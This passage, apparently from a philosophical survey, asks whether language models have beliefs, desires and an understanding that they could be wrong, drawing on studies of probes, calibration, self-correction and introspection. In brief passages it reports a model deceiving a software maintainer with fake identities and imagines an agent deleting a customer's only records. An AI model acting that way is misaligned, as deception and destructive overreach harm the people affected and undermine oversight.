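Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues presented at a conference in 2023. Li's team trained it on games of the board game Othello, written as lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. They then trained a second program, a probe, to work out from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But the probe might have been reconstructing the board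 from a record of the moves, without the model representing the board. To test this, the team altered the activations as if a disc had changed colour, and the model's moves changed accordingly.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a state belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

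| Condition | What it requires | How Othello-GPT does |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The states are mostly right about things the system is in a position to know | Well: the probe finds the correct board almost every time |
| Coherence | The states fit together logically | Unclear: the probe has to choose one colour or "empty" for each square, so some of the consistency may come from the probe |
| Uniformity | The system represents truth in the same way across different subjects | Hard to say: it copes with an opening missing from its training, but Othello is its only subject |
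| Use | The system uses the states to produce its outputs | Well: changing the states changes the moves |

Holism makes it hard to attribute beliefs to Othello-GPT. Davidson thought that a dog couldn't have a belief about a tree without some general beliefs about trees, and a system that processes only lists of moves can hardly have general beliefs about discs. Goldstein and Levinstein also report evidence that Othello-GPT selects moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few principles. A model trained on all kinds of text has far more connections between its states, but those states may not cohere as well.

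To test whether artificial systems have beliefs, we need a way to measure how confident a model is. Thomas Hofweber and colleagues proposed one in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024). Suppose we ask a model whether A is true, and it gives "yes" and similar answers a probability of 0.60, "no" and similar answers 0.20, and irrelevant replies the remaining 0.20. Ignoring the irrelevant replies, its confidence in A is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. If the model is coherent, its confidence in not-A should be 0.25. They argue that coherence norms like this one apply to some language models but not to others.

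Some failures of coherence are very odd. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein gives the example of a model that learned from the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" but couldn't say who the first woman in space was. If a person knew that fact but couldn't answer the question, we would wonder what she had really learned. Goldstein adds that GPT-4 had much less trouble of this kind than GPT-3.

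The philosopher Grace Helton adds a requirement close to error correction: people believe something only if they can change their minds about it in response to strong evidence. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it might seem unable to do this. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still take account of a correction for the rest of a conversation. But if Helton is right, the activations that change during the conversation could be beliefs, but not the information stored in the weights. Strangely, the model might then believe what a user told it five minutes ago but not that Paris is in France.

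### Starting from the answers

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that ChatGPT has a full set of attitudes, including understanding and desire. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and think it is a mistake to start by looking inside the model or with a theory of belief. They then argue that some mental capacities imply others, since whoever answers a question properly knows the answer, whoever knows something believes it, and whoever acts has intentions. To the objection that the model only predicts words, they reply that a low-level description of how a system works doesn't show what it lacks at a higher level.

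That reply is good, but the first step is questionable. A cash machine can answer how much money is in an account, yet it has no beliefs. The obvious response is that ChatGPT answers questions on almost any subject and can often explain its answers. But explaining why this matters requires some account of what belief involves, which Cappelen and Dever hoped to do without.

Their method also lets us use Davidson's chain in the opposite direction. He could add "whoever has beliefs has the concept of belief" to their list of connections. Someone already sure that ChatGPT has beliefs could then conclude that it grasps error, while someone sure that it doesn't grasp error could conclude that it has no beliefs. The connection alone gives us no reason to be surer of one starting point than the other.

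### When a trained tendency is a desire

Condition 2 requires desires as well as beliefs. After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through further training, which uses ratings from people or other AI systems to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. This may give a chatbot a strong tendency to be polite, but that doesn't mean it wants to be polite, since a ball has a strong tendency to roll downhill without wanting to.

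Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of desire, which distinguishes it from a mere tendency. On this account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Someone who wants a beer goes to the fridge if she believes there is beer there, and to the shop if she believes there isn't. A chatbot that ends every reply with "I hope this helps" has only a habit. If it wanted to help, it would adapt its replies to what it believed was helpful, for example by giving a short answer to a user in a hurry and a long one to a student.

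Coding agents, which are AI agents that write and repair software, do fairly well by this standard. They break a task into steps, run tests and try something else when the tests fail. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless give three reasons for caution:

- The user sets the agent's goal.
- Each session starts afresh, without a memory of earlier ones.
- Training, system instructions and the user's requests all influence the agent, with no clear order of priority among them.

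The objection that artificial systems only do what they are asked isn't very persuasive. A waiter brings soup because a customer ordered it, but he still wants to bring it. The objection that they keep no memory between sessions rules out only long-lasting desires, since a person with severe amnesia can want a cup of tea, and a memory that carried over would deal with it. Their inconsistency is a more serious objection. Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that a small change in the wording of a request can greatly change what a model does. If a model pursues one goal when the user says "please" and a different one when he doesn't, it is hard to see what we gain by attributing either goal to it.

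One response is that every conversation produces a new agent, so the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Another is that the model has a single aim behind all its outputs, such as pleasing the user, and that some of those outputs are lies. The second response fits almost any output, because almost anything a model writes could please somebody. The first is easier to test. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest giving a model the same game with differently worded instructions to see whether its plans stay the same.

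### Losing forty dollars

Goldstein, writing alone, argues that next-word prediction sets a limit that more training can't remove. Suppose that A and B can't both happen and that a model divides its probability between three views of how likely they are:

| View | Probability the model gives this view | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
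| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

We ask about A, B, and "A or B" in three separate conversations, and each time the model gives the answer it rates most probable. Its answers for A and B are 30 and 40 per cent, both from the first view. Its answer for "A or B" is 30 per cent, because the second and third views both give that figure and have a combined probability of 0.6. The model therefore gives "A or B" a lower probability than B alone.

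If the model bets according to these answers, it is bound to lose 40 dollars. Each bet pays 100 dollars if it wins. The model buys a bet on A for 30 dollars and a bet on B for 40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for 30, which leaves it 40 dollars down. If either A or B happens, it wins 100 dollars on one bet and pays 100 on another. If neither happens, none of the bets pays out. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

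A person with the same uncertainty could avoid this by averaging the three views. Her estimate for A would be 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 21 per cent. The same method would give 25 per cent for B and 46 per cent for "A or B", the sum of the other two.

A similar problem affects choices. If a model spreads its probability over several ways of ranking three options, it can choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Someone could then charge it a small fee for each swap and keep returning it to the option it started with. According to Goldstein, this happens because picking the most likely continuation of a text is a different task from picking the action that best satisfies one's desires. The model produces an output directly from probabilities, without anything that functions as a desire.

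The proof assumes that the model's probabilities respect what the sentences mean, and that the model is uncertain enough to give less than half of its probability to any one view. Goldstein argues that training keeps models uncertain. But a model can be practically certain that seven times eight is 56, and one that worked out the average before answering could be just as certain of 21 per cent. The proof also assumes that the questions come in separate conversations. Within a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text, so after saying 30 and 40 per cent, it can say 70. Goldstein accepts this, and suggests that the conversation rather than the underlying model might be the agent. He also admits that beliefs and desires could in principle exist deep inside the network, although the outputs would still lack the coherence he expects of rational action.

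People have inconsistent preferences too, so failing to be ideally rational doesn't show that something has no beliefs or desires. But Goldstein thinks human irrationality differs from a language model's. We can often explain why people fail to pursue what they want by pointing to particular biases or to noise. A language model isn't failing to pursue a goal, on this view, because it is simply following its token probabilities.

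### What explains the output

Goldstein's comparison assumes that explaining a system's behavior by token probabilities competes with explaining it by beliefs. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that the two explanations can be at different levels. When a committee member raises her arm, her neurons and muscles are involved, but we explain why she voted for the proposal by citing her intention. The algorithm may likewise be the wrong level for explaining why an AI system did one thing rather than another. List thinks that if we can't explain what the system does without attributing representations and goals to it, we have evidence that it really has them.

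List thinks the success of such explanations only indicates that a system has beliefs, much as a driving licence indicates that its owner can drive. Dennett, by contrast, thinks there is nothing more to having beliefs than the success of such explanations.

List's test also deals better with Davidson's heat-seeking missile. The ignorant observer needed to talk about beliefs to explain the missile, but the engineers who built it did not. Nobody has an explanation like the engineers' for a large language model. Knowing that the model follows its token probabilities doesn't tell us what it will do until we have calculated them.

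However, we must need beliefs and goals in particular to explain the system, not just some higher-level explanation. We can't predict a storm by tracking each molecule, but we can explain it by air pressure without attributing desires to it. For a language model, the rival explanation might be that it continues a conversation as the people in its training texts would have done. This explains small talk well, but it works less well for a coding agent repairing an unfamiliar program, because imitating a programmer doing that requires keeping track of what is in the program, which looks a good deal like having beliefs about it.

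The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a view he calls superficialism, on which having a belief means having enough of the dispositions we associate with it, whatever produces them. We therefore don't need to find anything beneath the behaviour that plays the role of the belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will usually say so if asked, go there if he wants one, infer that he can offer one to a guest, and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. If he has only some of these dispositions, it may be neither quite true nor quite false that he believes it.

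A language model has many of the dispositions to say and infer things, and suitable tools would give it some of the dispositions to act. It may have none of the dispositions to feel anything. A model whose answers varied with the wording of the question would be an in-between case of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein would also examine its activations, but Schwitzgebel thinks these could only help us predict how it would behave or what it would experience. Anyone who thinks that an enormous table of stored replies couldn't believe anything, however well it conversed, will find this dispositional view too generous.

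Schwitzgebel counts surprise among the dispositions involved in belief, but unlike Davidson, he doesn't require it. A machine that was never surprised in Davidson's sense could still have enough of the other dispositions to believe that there was beer in the fridge.

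## Whether language models grasp that they could be wrong

Suppose a language model believes that a file is in a certain folder. To satisfy the last two conditions of the chain, it must also understand that the file may be somewhere else, because the file's location doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Chatbots readily write that they can make mistakes, but this is little evidence that they understand this until we know what leads them to write it.

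### Knowing when to answer

A model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones might have some idea that it can be wrong. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers to which it assigns a 70 per cent probability are correct. Kadavath's team also had models answer a question and then estimate the probability that the answer was true, and these estimates helped distinguish true answers from false ones.

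Language models often answer confidently even when they don't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

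Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the level of confidence the examiner wants. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. Suppose t is 0.75, so that a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. With a 90 per cent chance it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

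To follow this rule, a program needs only an estimate and a threshold. The rats that declined to classify a noise faced the same rule with a threshold of one half, and a weak belief was enough to explain why they declined.

A program can even decline questions sensibly without estimating how likely it is to be right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. This reduced the number of wrong answers, but also the number of correct ones. Disagreement between answers is a good sign of ignorance, and the question about Kalai's birthday would have produced it. But a model can detect that two answers disagree without regarding either as something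 it believed.

It is just as hard to draw conclusions from a model that never declines. On the same set of questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still got slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer mistakes because it often declined. Developers who choose models by the number of correct answers will end up with models that guess, whether or not those models can recognise when they don't know.

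### Other people's mistakes

The three-year-old who insists that she always thought there were pencils in the sweet box seems to confuse what she believed with what is true. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models for a similar confusion. In some questions, a user states a belief and asks whether he holds it. For example, if he says he believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks whether he believes this, the correct answer is yes. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 per cent of the time when the belief was true, but only 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

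The newer models in the study averaged 95 per cent when the false belief belonged to a third person, so they have some way of separating belief from fact despite this failure. Developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, and perhaps the models were correcting the user instead of answering the question. The "first person" in these questions is the user, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can recognise a false belief of its own.

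Models do well on false-belief tasks too. Researchers at Microsoft gave GPT-4 a modern version of the story of Maxi's chocolate, in which Alice saves a photo in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 answered that Alice would look in the folder where she had put it. Michal Kosinski found that by June 2023 GPT-4 did as well as six-year-olds on a wider range of such tasks. Winnie Street and colleagues tested models on nested attitudes, such as what one person believes another wants a third to think. At six levels of nesting, GPT-4 was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for human adults.

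Some of these scores may be misleading. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to the stories led GPT-3.5 to answer wrongly, which suggests that it had memorised the standard versions. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), by James Strachan and colleagues, describes a different problem. The models read stories in which someone says something tactless out of ignorance. In one, a guest criticises curtains without knowing that her host has just bought them. The models had to say whether the speaker knew, and the correct answer was always no. Meta's LLaMA2-70B got a perfect score. When Strachan's team wrote new stories in which the speaker might well have known, they found that this score came largely from a tendency to say that nobody knew.

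Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that even a perfect score on new stories wouldn't show that a model has a theory of mind. He draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that nobody can learn what causes what from statistics alone. According to church records from Murcia in Spain, rain was 71 per cent more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The records fit the theory that prayer brings rain, but they fit equally well with the theory that droughts make people pray and also tend to end in rain. To choose between the two, a learner must already have some causal assumptions, and Pearl thinks that standard language models have none. Tiehen adds that understanding belief means understanding how beliefs cause people to act. On his view, models get the right answers by learning how words such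 as "believes" and "looks for" go together, and they don't have to infer beliefs as people do because the text mentions them explicitly.

The argument may work for a model that has only predicted text, but many models now also learn by acting. A coding agent in training changes a line of a program and finds out whether the tests pass, which is an experiment, unlike the passive record from Murcia.

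Tiehen also argues that a model that really understood minds would use that understanding, for instance by lying or making threats to get what it wanted. Regular behaviour of this kind, he says, would be far better evidence than any test score, but he found little sign of it. Mythos 5's attempt to fool a software maintainer with fake identities is the right sort of behaviour, because the plan could work only if the maintainer came to believe something false, but it is only a single episode.

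### Taking an answer back

A model might be good at predicting other people's mistakes and still never consider that it could be mistaken itself. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied whether models take back their own wrong answers without prompting. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City might name Hillary Clinton, but say in a separate conversation that she was born in Chicago. It has the information it needs to see that its first answer was wrong. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers like this from three small models and let each model continue writing after its answer. The models took back about 2 to 26 per cent of these answers, depending on the model and the type of question.

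To find out why the models took back so few answers, Yang and Jia trained a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to unrelated trivia questions, using only the model's activations. On questions about politicians, the probe was not very good at telling whether an answer was correct, but it was much better at predicting whether the model would take the answer back. Yang and Jia say the probe measures the model's momentary belief. When the model writes "Hillary Clinton", its activations usually resemble those that accompany correct answers, even though it has information that the answer is wrong.

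They then changed this state directly. When they pushed the activations towards "incorrect", the models took back more than 70 per cent of their answers, including correct ones, and when they pushed the other way, the models took back almost none. The question and the answer stayed the same throughout, so a retraction depends on something in the model that works like an assessment of the answer, not just on the words that came before.

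Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and often break off with "Wait, no". In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 models not trained to reason this way the same errors, such as 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Tsui uses the term "self-correction blind spot" for how much less often a model recovers when the error is in its own reply. A model that reaches the correct answer 80 per cent of the time when the error is the user's, and 20 per cent of the time when it is in its own reply, has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80, or 75 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across the 14 models, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 per cent.

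Tsui traces the blind spot to the example replies that developers use to train chatbots, which rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. The texts used to train reasoning models contain many such corrections. Training on just 5,306 examples with corrections reduced the blind spot by 76 per cent. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that models' disclosure of their failures is unstable under reinforcement learning. How often a model admits a mistake is therefore better evidence of how it was trained than of whether it understands what a mistake is.

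It is also hard to call these errors the model's own, because Tsui wrote most of them into the replies. The model had never been sure of those errors the way the woman was sure of her coin. When he took errors that models had actually made and not corrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted errors in a model's private working, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and asked it to check what it had done. They counted a correction only if the model named the wrong claim and rejected it. Then they repeated the claim word for word as a message from the user, a result from a tool, or an entry in the system's memory. Some of the changes were very large:

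| Model and task | Rejected the claim in its own working | Rejected it after the most effective relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 87% (memory) |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% (user) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% (user or memory) |
| gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model, arithmetic | 77% | 93% (user or memory) |

Each figure comes from only 30 trials, and the last increase could easily be due to chance. The relabelled versions also contained a second copy of the claim, which may have drawn attention to it. In another experiment with one model, setting the claim apart with brackets or a tag accounted for some of the improvement, and the label for the rest.

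Chen and colleagues also noticed that models often reached the correct final answer without mentioning the mistake. Malcolm's dog corrects an error in the same way when it leaves the oak for the maple. The models could have named the mistake, since many of them did when it seemed to be someone else's. People often see others' mistakes but not their own, and we don't conclude that they lack the idea of a mistake.

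A high rate of self-correction does not show a better grasp of error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) distinguishes between noticing an error, locating it, and fixing it. In its tests, weaker models such as GPT-3.5 corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that a stronger model avoids the easy mistakes, so the ones it still makes are harder to fix.

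### A second look

Language models usually produce an answer by choosing likely words. If a model always picks the most probable word and judges the result by the same probabilities, its own answer will always look best, so it is unclear how it could judge that answer to be wrong. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, argue that models have a second, partly independent way of assessing an answer. They compare the two processes to recalling a name and recognising one. You may say "Wellington" when you mean to name New Zealand's largest city, and realise it's wrong as soon as you hear yourself.

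Kumaran's team at Google DeepMind gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's smaller models. It answered 75.5 per cent of them correctly. The team then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether the answer was right. The model confirmed 98 per cent of its correct answers, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. On a second try at the questions, it scored 79.2 per cent. It always chose the most probable words, so the improvement could not have come from guessing again at random.

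Some signals predict which of its wrong answers the model will flag much better than others do. A predictor's score is how often it ranks a flagged error above a missed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probability the model gave to the words of its answer scored 0.48, its stated confidence scored 0.74, and a probe that read the activations at the line break just after the answer scored 0.96. These activations come before any request to check the answer, so the model had already done much of the assessment by the time it was asked. They also gave some indication of which errors the model would be able to fix, but with a score of only 0.61.

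This is good evidence that when such a model calls its answer wrong, it isn't only repeating what people say in that situation. But the model is assessing how well an answer fits a question, which it can do without any thought about having believed the answer. It assesses other answers in the same way, and Kumaran and colleagues found that it was even better at spotting wrong answers it hadn't given than its own. The evidence so far is therefore consistent with a model that assesses its own answers well without recognising them as its own.

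### The planted word

Davidson's woman notices whose belief it was. The nearest thing to her experience in a language model comes from experiments that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). The model reads that a painting is hanging crookedly on a wall and has to give the first word that comes to mind. Before it can reply, the experimenter fills in the reply with an unrelated word, "bread", and then asks the model whether it meant to say that. The model usually says it was an accident.

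The model could have inferred this from the conversation, since "bread" is an odd response to a crooked painting. So Lindsey repeated the experiment, but added a pattern that represents bread to the model's activations at a point before the word appeared. The text of the conversation was unchanged, but the model was now more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. The model's answers about whether it meant a word therefore seem to depend on its own earlier states as well as the text.

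The added pattern may only have made "bread" seem more appropriate when the model went back over the conversation, just as someone who has just walked past a bakery might find the word less odd. This would explain the change without the model comparing its reply with what it had been about to say. The result is suggestive, but it doesn't yet show that the model recognizes its earlier states as its own.

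In another experiment, Lindsey planted a concept in a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time, too rarely for its introspection to be relied on much. Newer models may do better, but what models write about their own errors is still a poor guide to the rest of their behaviour. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models that misjudged the ages of writers. It compared each model's explanation of its mistake with the same model's accuracy and confidence in other conversations, and found that the explanation did not always match them.

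People also do badly at this. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. They surely understood that they could be wrong, so a model that defends "bread" may understand this too but fail to apply it.

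### Does a model have the concept of truth?

Some critics think these experiments are irrelevant because a language model has no concept of truth. Harry Frankfurt's essay on bullshit distinguishes the liar, who cares about the truth because he wants to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Several writers have said that chatbots are bullshitters in this sense. The philosopher Emma Borg makes the related point that the standard governing a model's output is plausibility instead of truth. If these critics are right, a model that writes "I was wrong" doesn't understand what being right would mean.

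Cappelen and Dever reply in *Going Whole Hog* that critics seldom explain what having the concept of truth involves. Many philosophers who work on truth are deflationists, who think there is very little to the concept. On this view, to say that it is true that Bergen is in Norway is just to say that Bergen is in Norway, and anyone who can move between the two sentences understands the concept. ChatGPT does this easily. Cappelen and Dever say that if the critics have a richer concept in mind, it is up to them to describe it.

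Davidson did have a richer concept in mind, since he thought a believer must understand that how things are doesn't depend on what anyone believes. But a deflationist can describe this understanding without using the word "true". Grasping that I could be wrong about Bergen means grasping that I might believe it is in Norway when it isn't. The reply therefore shows that the critics are focusing on the wrong ability. A model can easily use the word "true" correctly, but it is harder to show that it can hold a thought about its own view together with a thought about how things are.

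Cappelen and Dever also argue that ChatGPT aims at the truth. Millions of people wrote the texts it learned from, and most of them were trying to say something true. Training on these texts gave the model the same aim, much as natural selection gives organs their functions. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of bullshit, although training on text also rewards a model for predicting people's mistakes. If a writer believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the model does best by predicting that he will say so.

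But a language model could aim perfectly at truth without grasping that it could be wrong. A frog's visual system has the function of detecting flies, yet the frog has no idea that it could be wrong about one.

### "I thought so, and I was wrong"

Suppose a coding agent writes, "I thought the file was in that folder, but I was wrong." The sentence reports an earlier view and compares it with the facts, but the agent could have produced both parts just by reading the conversation.

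An experimenter could find out whether the sentence depends on anything more by combining the two methods that Lindsey and Kumaran's team used. She would put a claim in the model's reply, as Lindsey did with "bread", and alter the model's earlier activations so that they either favoured the claim or didn't. She would then show the model evidence for the claim or against it. A model that grasped its errors should respond in four different ways:

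| | The evidence supports the claim | The evidence contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier activations favoured the claim** | "I thought so, and I was right." | "I thought so, but I was wrong." |
| **Earlier activations didn't favour it** | "I didn't think so, but it's true." | "I didn't think so, and it's false." |

A reader of the conversation could tell whether the evidence supported the claim, but not whether the model had really thought the claim was true, because the words before the evidence would be the same in every case. If a second model read the same conversation and did just as well, the first model's answers would show only that it was good at reading the conversation. The first model must also not have been trained on trials like these, since Tsui's 5,306 examples show how easily training can teach a model the language of correction.

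Lindsey's experiment tested only half of this. "Bread" was a strange thing to say, but no evidence emerged that it was false. Kumaran's model judged its answers false, but it could have done so without any record of having believed them. If a model passed the combined test, it would be very hard to argue that its "I was wrong" merely repeated human text.

A Davidsonian might still object that one mechanism that keeps track of the model's earlier states and another that compares claims with evidence could together produce all four answers, without either having to understand anything. But Haugeland's reply to Searle applies here too. The woman understands that she was wrong, even though her brain must contain mechanisms like these and none of them understands it.

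## Whether to require the grasp of error of artificial agents

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records. It then writes that it is sorry and should have checked for a backup. People will want to know why it deleted the records, whether it will do something similar again, and who should pay. A few may also ask whether it would be wrong to shut it down permanently. Whether the system is really an agent seems to matter to all these questions, but they may not all need the same definition of agency.

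### Agents and control devices

Requiring a grasp of error would separate agents from control devices such as thermostats and autopilots. These devices correct errors, and there is no obvious point at which error correction becomes sophisticated enough for agency, but they cannot think that they were wrong.

Less demanding definitions can exclude thermostats too. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, define an agent as a thing that something can be *up to*. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, though not whether it sheds hair, and nothing is up to an electric door. If the aim is only to exclude doors and thermostats, we don't need to require a grasp of error. Defenders of the requirement have to name something that only a grasp of error makes possible, and their best candidate is accountability.

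### Seeing an error as an error

People can make mistakes and still be morally responsible agents. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, says that this holds as long as others can get them to see their errors as errors and respond appropriately. He sorts failures by what caused them. Imagine three drivers who miss the same sign for a lower speed limit:

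- The first was avoiding a car that was overtaking her dangerously. She broke the rule, but we excuse her.
- The second was upset about work. He deserves a ticket, but we forgive him and he keeps his licence.
- The third was drunk, and it was his third time. He loses his licence because we no longer think he is competent to follow the rules.

The second and third drivers differ mainly in whether we can expect them to improve. Fleig-Goldstein applies the same idea to programs that generate images. When asked for a room with no elephant, some draw an elephant, apologise when the user complains, and then draw another. The first elephant could be an ordinary mistake, but repeating it after every apology suggests that the program can't do what we expect of someone who apologises.

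Fleig-Goldstein wants a test of accountability that doesn't depend on finding beliefs inside a system. He proposes changing the conditions a system works under and seeing whether it still does as well as those conditions allow. He calls the capacity to pass this test *meta-reflection* and argues that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has this capacity with respect to that goal. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 would often agree and apologise, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6. In his view, GPT-4 therefore has a real though limited commitment to getting sums right.

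But the test seems to measure less than the argument requires. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a smart toaster would be committed to toasting if it kept working when unplugged, fetched bread when it had none, and ordered more when the bread box was empty. That toaster would be very good at correcting errors, but it needn't think of anything as a mistake. He replies that its commitment would be too weak to make it responsible, and that a strong enough capacity to correct errors includes recognising them as errors. He may be right, but a Davidsonian will say that a system could become more persistent without ever recognising errors as errors.

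Apologies don't settle whether a chatbot can grasp that it could be wrong, either. Fleig-Goldstein cites experiments in which dogs looked guilty when they expected a scolding, whether or not they had done anything wrong. A chatbot's apology could similarly be a response to the user's annoyance.

Another approach ties responsibility to whether a system responds to reasons. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call the process behind an action weakly reasons-responsive if it would have responded to a good reason to act differently in at least one possible situation. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that current reasoning models meet this standard, and that those which also tend to preserve themselves are "emergent agents". She thinks fuller agency would also require continuity over time and a stable personality. The agent on the server would be weakly responsive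 if a note reading "only copy" would have stopped it. To respond to the note, it would need information about the records, but it wouldn't need to think about its own beliefs. To answer for the deletion afterwards, however, it would have to recognise that it had acted on a false belief about what was backed up.

Accountability gives us a fairly good reason to require a grasp of error, but only of systems we want to hold accountable. A toddler who throws a cup is acting, even though nobody holds her responsible. Fleig-Goldstein says he is discussing a more demanding kind of agency than pursuing goals through belief-like states.

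### Who gets the blame

A company that says its agent "decided" to delete records may sound as if it had no part in the deletion. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle warn that calling a product an agent can shift blame from its makers to the product. They use the term "agency washing" when companies avoid liability this way. They also examined six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. All six required an agent to control its behaviour and organise it to achieve something, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any kind of accountability, such as an expectation that an agent will return a favour.

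A stricter definition might prevent agency washing, since a company couldn't blame a product that couldn't grasp that it might be wrong. But Timaite and Castelle don't propose one, because they deny that agency is a property of individuals at all. On their view, people make something an agent by treating it as answerable, much as California has granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate. Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users whether they would blame an AI agent for a failure, or give it a gift and expect one in return. If these questions sound absurd, the system isn't yet an agent in their sense.

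We partly choose whom to hold answerable, but we usually have reasons, and these can be facts about the person or thing in question. For example, we don't hold dogs to promises, because dogs don't understand promises. Timaite and Castelle explain how people come to treat something as an agent, but they say less about when people would be right to do so.

The stricter definition wouldn't give much protection. A company could point to its chatbot's fluent apologies as evidence that the chatbot grasps its errors and should take the blame. The customer could also get compensation without anyone having to decide whether the system is an agent or what it understood. An employer can be vicariously liable for what an employee does at work, even though the employee is an agent. Timaite and Castelle mention legal scholars who think vicarious liability also suits AI agents.

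### Baker's chain

In 1981, the American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker gave an argument about machines that resembles Davidson's chain. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets it out:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines cannot have such a perspective.
4. Therefore, machines cannot be agents.

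The first-person perspective is irreducible because thinking of oneself as "I" differs from thinking of oneself under any description. Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. Baker thought that to intend something is to endorse a thought of the form "I shall do A". She also thought that computers have only third-person information, and that no amount of it could produce a first-person thought. She concluded that computers can't even "try to avoid mistakes", because that would involve intending to follow a rule.

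Berkich rejects the second premise with the example of Thog, a caveman who climbs a tree on purpose when a sabre-toothed tiger appears, but has no time to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger". On Davidson's account of intention, Thog only needs to want to get away and to believe that climbing will achieve this. The belief has to be about Thog, but he doesn't have to think of himself as "I".

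Berkich also argues that Baker's picture of machines fits a toy car that follows a route cut into a plastic disk, but not machines that get information no programmer gave them. For example, mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and chose their own routes. Berkich considers this a very crude way of forming intentions, and admits that showing that a computer can have beliefs and desires would take further argument.

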